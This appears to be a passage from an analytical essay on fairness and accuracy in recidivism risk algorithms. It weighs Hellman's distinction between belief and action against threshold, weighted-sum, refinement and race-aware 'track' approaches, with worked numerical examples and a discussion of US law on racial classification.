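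An official could also equalise false positive rates by making the scores less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, tried this on the Broward County data. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into increasingly large groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. With a fixed threshold of 25 percent, this lowered the false positive rate for black defendants, because fewer of them scored above the threshold. But it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than guesses. The probability that a random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender had fallen from .76 to .57, where .5 is no better than guessing. By then, chance more than risk determined which black defendants were above the threshold. Hellman's distinction is a good reason to reject this method, which makes beliefs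 less accurate in order to change decisions that officials could change directly.

Officials could try to avoid this trade-off by changing how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers cases in which people respond to the way an algorithm will classify them. Officials can then adjust rewards until both groups behave well equally often, which allows a test to have both equal error rates and predictive parity. But if behaving well tends to be harder for members of one group, this works only if the stakes are higher for that group, so officials would be replacing one difference in treatment with another.

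### What Hellman asks for instead

Hellman wants officials to weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for each group. This official was already doing so, so Hellman does not ask her to hold a lottery. After the lottery, the official would detain people from group B while releasing people from group A with the same risk.

Hellman thinks American law would let designers aim for equal error ratios, or for "some amalgam" of that and predictive parity, as long as they did not set a different cut-off for each race. But Corbett-Davies and Goel report that setting different cut-offs usually equalises false positive rates with the least loss. If Hellman's reading of the law is right, designers who want equal rates may have to accept a greater loss.

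Hellman endorses Mayson's proposal to make high scores less harmful, and describes its aim as equalising the overall burden of errors where we can't equalise the rates. This might sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose the official could replace jail with weekly phone calls that prevented just as much crime and did a tenth as much harm to people who didn't need them. By the threshold formula, she should call everyone whose risk is above .1/1.1, or .09. That includes everybody in both groups, so the error rates would be equal. She would call 118 harmless people, but this would do as much harm as 11.8 of her original errors, compared with 40 before. It is very optimistic to assume that phone calls work as well as jail, but the example shows that the harm done by equal treatment depends on what officials can do.

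The tradeoff also depends on how good the evidence is. The official uses a lottery because she cannot tell which low-risk people will reoffend. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that researchers have sometimes improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data.

Hellman's distinction therefore does little to remove the conflict for people who, like David Gray Grant, think that fairness requires error rate balance. They can agree with everything she says about belief and still have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for the sake of equal error rates.

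### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that officials should usually estimate each person's risk as well as they can and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose that detaining someone costs c, and that preventing a crime is worth b. The cost is certain, but the benefit comes only if the person would have committed a crime. If that person's risk is r, detention is worthwhile when

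r × b > c

so the threshold is c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the official should detain people whose risk is above .5. This is the earlier threshold formula in other terms. A false positive costs c, and a false negative costs b − c, because detaining the offender would also have cost c. As long as b and c are the same for everyone, using two thresholds means detaining some people while releasing others whose detention would have done more good.

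In the Broward data, 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one more violent crime, which makes the best threshold for detention a 25 percent risk. The best thresholds that equalise the false positive rates are then 31 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (Their paper states these the other way round, which must be a slip, because a lower threshold for black defendants would widen the gap in false positive rates.) At the new thresholds, officials would detain about six white defendants to prevent one violent crime, but would not detain four black defendants to do the same.

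Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this hurts both groups. White defendants face too strict a standard, and if the victims of crime mostly live in the offender's own community, black communities get too little protection. But a black defendant with a 28 percent risk is better off, because he goes free when he would otherwise have been in jail, and Hellman's comparison concerns only the people the algorithm scores.

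The claim that everyone loses is more convincing in medicine. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 and added an example about screening for diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent, they screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79 and 67 percent. To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors could use thresholds of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans for whom a test is worthwhile and screen some white Americans for whom it isn't. Almost all the costs and benefits of a test fall on the patient, so nobody else's gain makes up for these losses.

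Detention harms one person and mostly benefits others. The rewritten paper treats decisions that affect other people separately. Its main example is college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. It recommends facing such trade-offs directly instead of imposing a statistical formula.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also doubt that a lower false positive rate means that a group is better off. They imagine prosecutors pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. In the example, suppose the police arrest 120 more people from group A who pose no risk, and the official releases them all. She still detains 10 harmless people from group A, but now out of 170 instead of 50, so the group's false positive rate falls to .06, the same as in group B. It is hard to believe that arresting 120 more harmless people has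 improved fairness.

Hellman cites Corbett-Davies and Goel when she concedes that error rates don't directly show how anyone weighs errors. They also recommend separating the estimation of risk from the choice of policy, which is close to her division between belief and action. The main difference is that she still thinks a gap in error ratios is a reason to investigate.

### What a single threshold leaves out

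The argument for a single threshold requires good estimates of risk, and calibration does not guarantee them. If the official wanted to favour group B, she could give every member the group's average risk of .32. This score is calibrated, since 32 of the 100 will reoffend. It is also below the .5 threshold, so she would release everyone in group B while still detaining half of group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only on their neighbourhood so that it can turn away black applicants who would have repaid. In both cases the decision-maker ignores evidence about individuals. By Hellman's own standard for belief, the official should have a confidence of .8 in reoffending for some members of group B and .2 for the rest.

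The estimates must also concern the right outcome. If the risk of crime is what matters, but police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a single threshold for the risk of *arrest* will hold black people to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this may be the most serious obstacle to fair algorithms, and they suggest predicting violent offences, for which arrest records seem to be less biased.

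Long pointed out that even with perfect estimates, the best threshold varies if detention harms some people more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of single parents, whose detention may do society more harm, and they accept that the same reasoning could support different thresholds for different races. Hellman could accept a different threshold for single parents, but not thresholds that differ by race.

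The harm done by detaining one person may also depend on how many others are in jail. For example, each further detention may do more damage in a neighbourhood that has already lost many parents and workers. If so, an official cannot find the best policy by considering defendants one at a time, because the right decision about each depends on the decisions about the others. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this limit to considering defendants separately. In such cases, someone could reasonably care how errors are spread between groups, because the spread affects how much harm the errors do.

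### Accuracy and fairness as values to be weighed

Many researchers would reject Hellman's division and treat accuracy and fairness as two good features of an algorithm, to be traded against each other. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both should rank algorithms by a weighted sum:

overall value = constant + (weight × value of accuracy) + (weight × value of fairness)

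There can be a separate term for each measure of accuracy or fairness that the person cares about, and the term's value need not be proportional to the measure. For example, someone might care a lot about removing a large racial gap but very little about removing a tiny one.

The argument applies the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the interests of different people. Kinney imagines a set of judges, each of whom cares about only one measure. He requires that if every judge is indifferent between two gambles, the overall ranking places them equally.

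Suppose an agency is choosing between two untested tools. Tool X is equally likely to be both accurate and fair or to be neither. Tool Y is equally likely to be accurate but unfair or fair but inaccurate. If each virtue is worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, a judge who cares only about accuracy expects .5 from either tool, and so does a judge who cares only about fairness. Kinney's condition therefore requires the agency to be indifferent between X and Y. A weighted sum gives this result whatever the weights. If the agency multiplied the two values, X would be worth .5 on average and Y would be worth nothing, which would violate the condition. Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum satisfies the condition for every pair of gambles.

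An agency could reasonably prefer Y, because X might be both inaccurate and unfair. Kinney considers a similar objection by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who think we should care about how people end up, not just their prospects. He replies that this matters when the gambles affect real people, but his judges are imaginary and nobody wrongs them by letting them lose. He is right about the judges, but defendants are real, and a tool with both faults might hurt them more than the two faults would separately.

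Kinney allows the agency to add a term for such interactions, such as an extra deduction for any tool that is both inaccurate and unfair. This answers the objection but weakens the conclusion, because almost any ranking can count as a weighted sum if a term can depend on accuracy and fairness together in any way the agency likes. Kinney also notes that a different condition, under which the overall ranking must favour a gamble whenever every judge strictly prefers it, would not require a weighted sum.

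The theorem does not determine the weights, and Kinney leaves them to moral and political debate. His condition alone would even allow a weight of zero for fairness. His illustration with COMPAS shows that the result also depends on how he converts each measure into a value. He treats a score of 7 as a 70 percent probability, and so on, and calculates two measures of accuracy. For fairness, he compares how readily COMPAS flagged black and other defendants who did not reoffend, and finds a gap of about 14.5 percentage points. When he converts each shortfall into a value by dividing 1 by it, COMPAS gets 6.90 for fairness but only 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy. Its total is then highest when only fairness counts, which Kinney admits is strange given what ProPublica found. If he instead uses the logarithm of 6.90, the value of fairness drops to 1.93, and the total is highest when only the first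 measure of accuracy counts. Kinney warns that a single total means little and that the method is for comparing algorithms. Even so, two agencies that agreed on the facts and the weights could rank algorithms differently if they converted the measures differently.

### Whether accuracy is an end or a means

Kinney's argument doesn't depend on why someone cares about accuracy, but the reason affects how much fairness they should give up for it. Suppose new information lets the official divide the 50 people in group A with scores of .8 into 25 at .9 and 25 at .7. The scores become more accurate, with their average squared error falling from .16 to .15. But she still detains all 50, because both new scores are above her threshold of .5. She should accept at least a slight loss of fairness for this improvement if accuracy is valuable in itself. If accuracy is valuable only because it leads to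 better decisions, she should accept none, unless the new scores would help someone with a different threshold.

The second view of accuracy seems right for courts, which do not score defendants just to have accurate beliefs about them. It also suits Hellman, who values accurate scores mainly as information for people who must act. She has another reason to resist weighing accuracy against fairness when choosing scores. Kinney measures both on an algorithm's predictions, so his sum could favour a tool that reports a risk of .3 for people when the evidence about them supports .2, if this narrowed a gap between groups. On Hellman's view, the tool should report .2, and officials should consider fairness when they decide what to do.

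Hellman could accept a weighted sum of reasons for action. The official would count the harm of her mistakes instead of the inaccuracy of her scores, and could add a term for the gap in false positive rates. In the lottery, closing a gap of 14 percentage points adds 7.2 errors, or about half an error per point. If the official gives each point the same weight, she should detain all 12 people when that weight is greater than this, and none when it is less. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) analyses such trade-offs more generally and finds that the best decision rules use thresholds, but that some of them select the people *below* the threshold.

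Much of Hellman's account of action already involves weighing, since she thinks that other reasons can outweigh the duty not to compound an injustice and that benefits to people outside the algorithm matter morally. But she would give the gap itself no weight, because she treats it only as a sign of possible unfairness. The official who weighs everyone's errors equally has no unequal weighing to correct, so on Hellman's view the 7.2 extra errors would not make the decisions fairer.

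If the sum instead included a term for actual unequal treatment, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. An official could then justify a lower standard of proof for black defendants by showing that it would prevent enough crime. Someone who thinks nothing could justify this must treat fairness as a limit on which policies officials may consider, not as one more value in the sum. American constitutional law is slightly more permissive. Hellman explains that courts let a government treat people differently by race only if it has a compelling interest in doing so.

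## Whether more accurate prediction makes decisions fairer

Hellman's other way of reconciling accuracy and fairness is to improve the evidence, which an official weighing the two takes as given. She points out that equal predictive accuracy and equal error rates conflict only when base rates differ and the test makes mistakes. Designers can't change the base rates, but they can reduce the mistakes. According to Hellman, this also narrows the difference between the groups' error ratios, and she considers improving accuracy the most promising way to make algorithms fairer.

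A more accurate tool naturally makes fewer mistakes, but the claim about the difference between groups needs an argument. Hellman supports it by citing a computer science paper by Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*.

### What Garg and colleagues proved

Suppose a lender scores two groups of applicants on their probability of repaying a loan. In the first group, everyone scores 0 or 1, and the scores are always right. In the second, everyone scores .5, and half of them would repay. Both sets of scores are calibrated. If the lender accepts only people who score at least .7, every reliable borrower in the first group gets a loan and nobody in the second does. Lowering the threshold to .5 for the second group would let in as many bad borrowers as good ones, because the lender cannot tell them apart. Garg and colleagues use this example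 to argue that losses that seem to result from making decisions fairer sometimes result from knowing too little about one group.

They measure how informative a calibrated score is with a formula in which s is a person's score:

information = 1 − 4 × average of s(1 − s)

The formula gives 0 if everyone scores .5 and 1 if everyone scores 0 or 1. But a more informative score does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose one tool gives 40 of 100 applicants a .75 chance of repaying and the other 60 a one-third chance. Another tool gives 25 applicants no chance and the other 75 a two-thirds chance. By the formula, the second tool has twice as much information (.33 against .17), because it is certain that 25 applicants won't repay. Yet a lender with a threshold of .7 could lend to 40 people using the first tool and to nobody using the second.

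Garg and colleagues therefore rely on a stricter kind of improvement, which they call a *refinement*. A new calibrated score refines an old one if the new scores of the people who shared any given old score average to that old score. The new score separates people whom the old one grouped together and keeps all the information in the old one. The lender's second tool does not refine the first, because the 40 people who scored .75 on the first cannot average .75 on the second, whose highest score is two thirds.

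Garg and colleagues proved that if a decision-maker switches to a refined score and still selects the same share of a group, starting with the highest scores, her true positive rate and positive predictive value cannot fall, and her false positive rate cannot rise. If she knew everyone's true chances, her best option would be to select the people with the highest ones. The old score is calibrated to the new score just as it is to the true chances, so we can treat the new score as if it were the true chances. Selecting from the top of the new list is therefore at least as good as selecting from the top of the old one.

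They derived their main theorem from this. For any rule the decision-maker used with the old scores, there is a rule using the new scores that does at least as much good and keeps the gap between the groups the same. She can instead do the same amount of good with a gap that is no larger. This holds whether she measures the gap by selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

The theorem has conditions that matter for Hellman:

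- Both the old and the new scores must be calibrated within each group.
- The new scores must refine the old ones in each group separately. Garg and colleagues describe a score that is a refinement for the population as a whole but has lost all its information about one group.
- The decision-maker may set a different threshold for each group, which Hellman thinks American law forbids when the groups are races.

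The theorem also concerns the best rule for achieving a decision-maker's chosen goals, and it doesn't guarantee that the gap will shrink if she carries on as before. Garg and colleagues warn, for instance, that a lender who must select equal shares of both groups might use better information to lend to fewer people in the minority, after learning that fewer of them are good risks.

### Sharper scores for groups A and B

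We can extend the example of the official with groups A and B to see how much accuracy could achieve, though this calculation is not Hellman's or Garg and colleagues'. Suppose better evidence lets the official replace her scores of .8 and .2 with .95 and .05. The base rates stay at .50 and .32, and she still detains everyone who scores above .5. In group B, 30 people now score .95 and 70 score .05.

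| | A, old scores | B, old scores | A, new scores | B, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People detained | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| False negatives | 10 | 16 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| False positive rate | .20 | .06 | .05 | .02 |
| False negative rate | .20 | .50 | .05 | .11 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 1 | .12 | 1 | .20 |

The official now makes 10 mistakes instead of 40. The gap in false positive rates falls from .14 to .03, and the gap in false negative rates from .30 to .06. Changing some of her decisions to equalise both rates would now add about 4 errors instead of about 14. Anyone who cares about error rate balance should welcome the improvement.

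Hellman's own measure hardly moves. Group B's error ratio rises from .12 to .20, still far from the 1 in group A, and further improvement will not close the distance. Write b for the base rate and e for the small chance that any one score misleads. When e is close to zero, the official detains roughly a share b of the group, so the false positive rate is about e × b/(1 − b) and the false negative rate about e × (1 − b)/b. Dividing one by the other gives

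error ratio ≈ [b / (1 − b)]²

As errors become rarer, the ratio for group B approaches (.32/.68)², or about .22, a limit that does not depend on the chance of error. Other patterns of improvement would have other limits. In this example, Hellman is right that accuracy reduces the divergence in error ratios, but the reduction is small.

This damages Hellman's argument less than it may seem to, since she treats unequal ratios only as a warning sign. Better scores reduce the number of people harmed by mistakes, but they can also reduce real unfairness. For example, a prejudiced official might detain people from group A if their risk is above .5 but people from group B only if it is above .9. With the old scores, she would detain half of group A and nobody from group B. With the new ones, nobody's score lies between her two thresholds, so she would detain exactly the people a fair official would,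 even though she is as prejudiced as before.

More accurate prediction can also widen the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose the fair official keeps her old scores but learns that, of the 50 low-risk people in group A, 15 have a risk of .6 and the other 35 a risk of about .03. The new scores refine the old ones, and her errors in group A fall from 20 to 17. But she now detains the 15 as well, and 6 of them would not have reoffended. Group A's false positive rate rises from .20 to .32, while group B's is still .06. She could prevent this by continuing to release the 15, but she ought to detain them by her own weighing of the errors. So better accuracy can lead an official who applies a single threshold to jail more harmless people from the group that already had more of them in jail.

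### Using race to interpret other evidence

Hellman proposes to improve accuracy by letting algorithms use race to determine which other factors count. Researchers she cites suggest that unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. An algorithm given defendants' race could count unstable housing for white defendants and ignore it for black defendants. Hellman calls these separate *tracks*. She contrasts them with separate cut-offs, such as labelling white defendants "high risk" at a score of 6 and black defendants at 8. She thinks the law clearly rules out the cut-offs but may permit the tracks.

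In her other examples, too, someone who ignores a person's group misreads the evidence. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, a past arrest for selling drugs may be weaker evidence of a black defendant's future conduct than of a white defendant's. A social network might treat a unique name as a sign of a fake profile, which makes sense for names of European origin but not for Native American names, since many Native American cultures value unique names.

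An invented version of the housing example has 100 white and 100 black defendants, and half of each group has unstable housing. Among white defendants, 70 percent of those with unstable housing and 30 percent of the rest reoffend. Among black defendants, 40 percent reoffend regardless of housing. A tool that doesn't use race gives everyone with unstable housing a score of .55 and everyone else .35, and officials detain people who score above .5. A tool with a separate track for each race gives white defendants .7 or .3, depending on housing, and all black defendants .4. The decisions about white defendants stay the same.

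| | White, either tool | Black, without race | Black, with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| False positives | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| False negatives | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| False positive rate | .30 | .50 | 0 |
| False negative rate | .30 | .50 | 1 |

Access to defendants' race reduces the errors about black defendants from 50 to 40. It also stops officials from jailing 50 black defendants because of a trait that revealed nothing about them, which was an obvious injustice. These decisions are fairer by Hellman's standard because officials now treat people with the same real risk alike.

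The error rates, however, have moved further apart. The gap in false positive rates was .20 and is now .30 in the opposite direction, and the gap in false negative rates has grown from .20 to .70. Garg and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that the old scores were calibrated within each group, and they weren't, since the old tool gave housing the wrong weight for one race. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support the kind of improvement Hellman recommends. To bring the error rates closer together as well, the designers would need to find something that does predict reoffending among black defendants.

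### Evidence from tools that use race

The best-known test of the idea on criminal records is *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020). Skeem and Lowenkamp compared three ways of "debiasing" an algorithm that predicts arrest for a violent crime. Their matched sample was 67,784 black and white people under federal supervision who had scores from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool used for people on probation or released from prison. Some versions of the algorithm omitted race or "blinded" its effects, while another had access to it.

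All the versions predicted about equally well. The probability that a random person who was arrested scored higher than a random person who wasn't ranged only from .71 to .72. The versions differed more in how strongly their scores correlated with race (from 0 to .21) and in how they balanced equal positive predictive values against equal false positive rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that access to data on race can produce the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates.

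This supports Hellman's proposal better than it supports her general claim about accuracy. Since the algorithms ranked people almost equally well, the one with access to race can't have become fairer by making far better predictions. It seems to have distributed about the same amount of error differently. Skeem and Lowenkamp also hold that trade-offs in fairness are inherent in predicting reoffending, whether a person or an algorithm does it. The improvement imagined for groups A and B is much larger than any in their study. In group A, going from scores of .8 and .2 to .95 and .05 raises the same measure of ranking from .80 to .95.

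*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) is a closer test of Hellman's separate tracks. It compared four ways of handling race and ethnicity in models that help doctors decide how closely to monitor patients after surgery. The model that left out race and ethnicity was less well calibrated for minority patients than for white patients and missed a larger share of minority patients' recurrences. Including race and ethnicity as a variable reduced both problems, but fitting a separate model for each group brought no further benefit, probably because some groups were small. A separate track is fitted only to its own group's records, so it may be least reliable for the smallest minorities.

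Designers with better models still have to choose between standards of fairness. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) presents models that surpassed the previous state of the art at forecasting both general and violent reoffending, but these models needed separate adjustments for each definition of fairness. Improved but imperfect accuracy can still narrow the gap between groups, and a small gap may not be worth disputing.

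### Hellman's legal argument

When a government classifies people by race, American courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest. Hellman argues that this may still leave room for some uses of race in a court's algorithm, because courts have allowed some racial classifications without applying strict scrutiny. Most designers assume that any such use is ruled out.

In 2000 a federal court in Texas let the government go on asking people their race in the census, on the ground that collecting information is different from using it. In another case, a crime victim in Oneonta, New York, described her attacker as a black man, and the police sought out and questioned black residents. A federal appeals court held that this was not racial discrimination. Hellman explains the ruling by saying that the police relied on the generalisation that witnesses' descriptions are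 often accurate, not on a generalisation about black people.

Hellman draws two principles from these cases. A racial classification is disparate treatment only if its effect on people is relatively direct and it relies on a generalisation about a racial group. She thinks separate tracks meet neither condition, because race determines which other facts the algorithm considers, and the generalisation is about what housing indicates, given a person's race. She adds that the Supreme Court had not ruled on either example and that the case law may not be consistent enough to support any principle.

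*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* disputes both steps. Suppose two burglars, one white and one black, each have two convictions for drug possession and are otherwise alike. The rest of each man's record adds up to 6 points, and 10 points means "high risk". The white track adds 2 points for each drug conviction and the black track adds 1, because the police arrest black people for drugs more readily. The white man therefore has 10 points and the black man has 8. Race alone explains why only the white man is "high risk", and it's hard to imagine a more direct effect.

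The paper also argues that the algorithm does need a generalisation about a racial group. Using housing to score a white defendant requires the assumption that white people with unstable housing tend to reoffend at a certain rate, whereas the police in Oneonta did not have to assume anything about how black people behave. Both objections seem right, and together they make her legal distinction between tracks and cut-offs look weak.

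The distinction may depend on how designers write the software. Suppose a race-blind score exaggerates black defendants' risk, so that a black defendant who scores 8 is as dangerous as a white defendant who scores 6. Designers could correct the scores by scoring black and white defendants separately and then use one cut-off, or they could keep the race-blind scores and use a cut-off of 6 for white defendants and 8 for black defendants. Officials would detain the same people either way.

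Hellman could draw a better line by using her own division between belief and action. In this example, race is evidence of how dangerous someone is, and officials accept the same actual risk from everyone. If the scores already meant the same for both races, cut-offs of 6 and 8 would mean accepting more risk from black defendants than from white ones. Race would then affect the standard for acting as well as the belief. That is a moral difference, though courts may not recognise it. Drawing the line there won't satisfy people who think it wrong to form beliefs about a stranger from statistics about race.

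*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* draws a different moral contrast, between a higher cut-off for black defendants and separate tracks for each race. If only black defendants get the higher cut-off, every white defendant who would stay out of trouble has reason to want it too. Separate tracks need not have this effect. They can reduce the average risk of a wrongful "high risk" label in both groups, although some people in each will do worse than they would have on the other track. The paper still does not conclude that separate cut-offs are wrong. Raising the cut-off for black defendants leaves white defendants no worse off than before, whereas preferential hiring takes jobs from other applicants because the number of jobs is limited. This comparison leaves out the victims of the crimes that some people released under a higher cut-off will commit.

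### The law since 2020

In June 2023, after Hellman wrote, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina and ended the use of race as such in university admissions. The majority held that a university may not count an applicant's race against them or use it as a stereotype. The case did not involve risk scores, the census or descriptions of suspects, so Hellman can still argue that tracks escape strict scrutiny. But if tracks rest on generalisations about racial groups, a court that follows the ruling will probably be hostile to them. The white burglar with 10 points could say that his race had counted against him. Defenders of tracks might answer that accurate prediction benefits both races, but that argument is harder to make under strict scrutiny now than it was in 2020.

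The federal government has also turned against *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a rule that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without good reason. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allows. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for the organisations it funds, which include many police forces and courts. Disparate impact remains part of employment law, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But officials who use tools like COMPAS now face less federal pressure to look for racial gaps in error rates, and the courts have made it riskier to use race to reduce those gaps.

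Designers can still improve accuracy in ways that ignore race, such as collecting better records. Hellman also argues that they may choose a race-neutral algorithm partly because it narrows a racial gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court stopped New Haven from discarding the results of a promotion exam that few minority firefighters had passed. Hellman reads the decision as protecting identifiable people who had already prepared for that exam, so it does not stop anyone from changing a test before people have relied on it.

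### Accuracy about arrests

Any measure of a recidivism tool's accuracy compares its predictions with a record, usually of arrests. Hellman illustrates the problem with arrest records using *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that the police arrested far more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that the police might arrest reckless young men and escort reckless young women home.

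If arrests are a biased record of crime, a tool can become more accurate about the record and less fair to the people it scores. Suppose 40 percent of black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the black reoffenders and half of the white ones. The rearrest rates are then 30 and 20 percent. If the groups are the same size and no other information is available, a tool without access to race gives everyone a 25 percent risk of rearrest. A tool with access to race gives black defendants 30 percent and white defendants 20 percent, which is more accurate about arrests. But the two groups are equally likely to reoffend, and only the first tool's scores reflect this. If officials use the second tool and detain everyone who scores above 28 percent, they will jail every black defendant and no white ones.

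Biased outcome data are a serious problem for Hellman's proposal. Access to race helps a tool discount a biased input, such as old drug arrests, only if the outcome it learns to predict is recorded fairly. If the outcome is biased too, a tool with access to race will reproduce that bias more exactly. Predicting only violent arrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp did, may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

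In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the Oxford law professor Cofone (2025) uses this to deny that accuracy and fairness generally conflict. A model predicts something measurable, such as rearrest, as a stand-in for what people care about. If adjusting the model for fairness appears to make it less accurate, it may only have become worse at predicting the stand-in. Cofone reports that some criminologists put the likelihood of arrest for black suspects at more than twice that for white suspects, while others find a gap of between 9 and 22 percent. Releasing more black defendants than the arrest data would support could therefore correct an error in those data.

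Cofone thinks a real trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires three things. The definition of fairness must not already include accuracy, the measured outcome must closely track the one that matters, and the measured outcome must not be biased. The third condition is convincing, and the example of the two tools supports it. The first is not convincing, because a standard can compare accuracy between groups and still make decisions less accurate overall. Cofone counts equal error rates as a definition that includes accuracy, so that meeting it cannot reduce accuracy. But the data on groups A and B are perfectly good, and the official could equalise their error rates only by making about 14 more mistakes.

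Designers also can't tell from a biased record how large the correction should be. Cofone concedes that a fairness adjustment may correct too little or too much, and the estimates he cites of the bias in arrests are so far apart that a designer could easily do either. Designers can't use the usual error rates to find out which they have done, because those rates are calculated from the same records. For example, a white defendant who is rated low risk and reoffends without being caught counts as a correct prediction.

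Better records of crime would help with all of this, but they would not address Hellman's other concern, that officials may compound an injustice by acting on its effects. Garg and colleagues describe a way to add a yes-or-no trait to an existing score, which improves the score more when the trait better separates people who reoffend from people who don't. A parole board that added childhood abuse to its score might therefore make fewer mistakes but compound more injustices.
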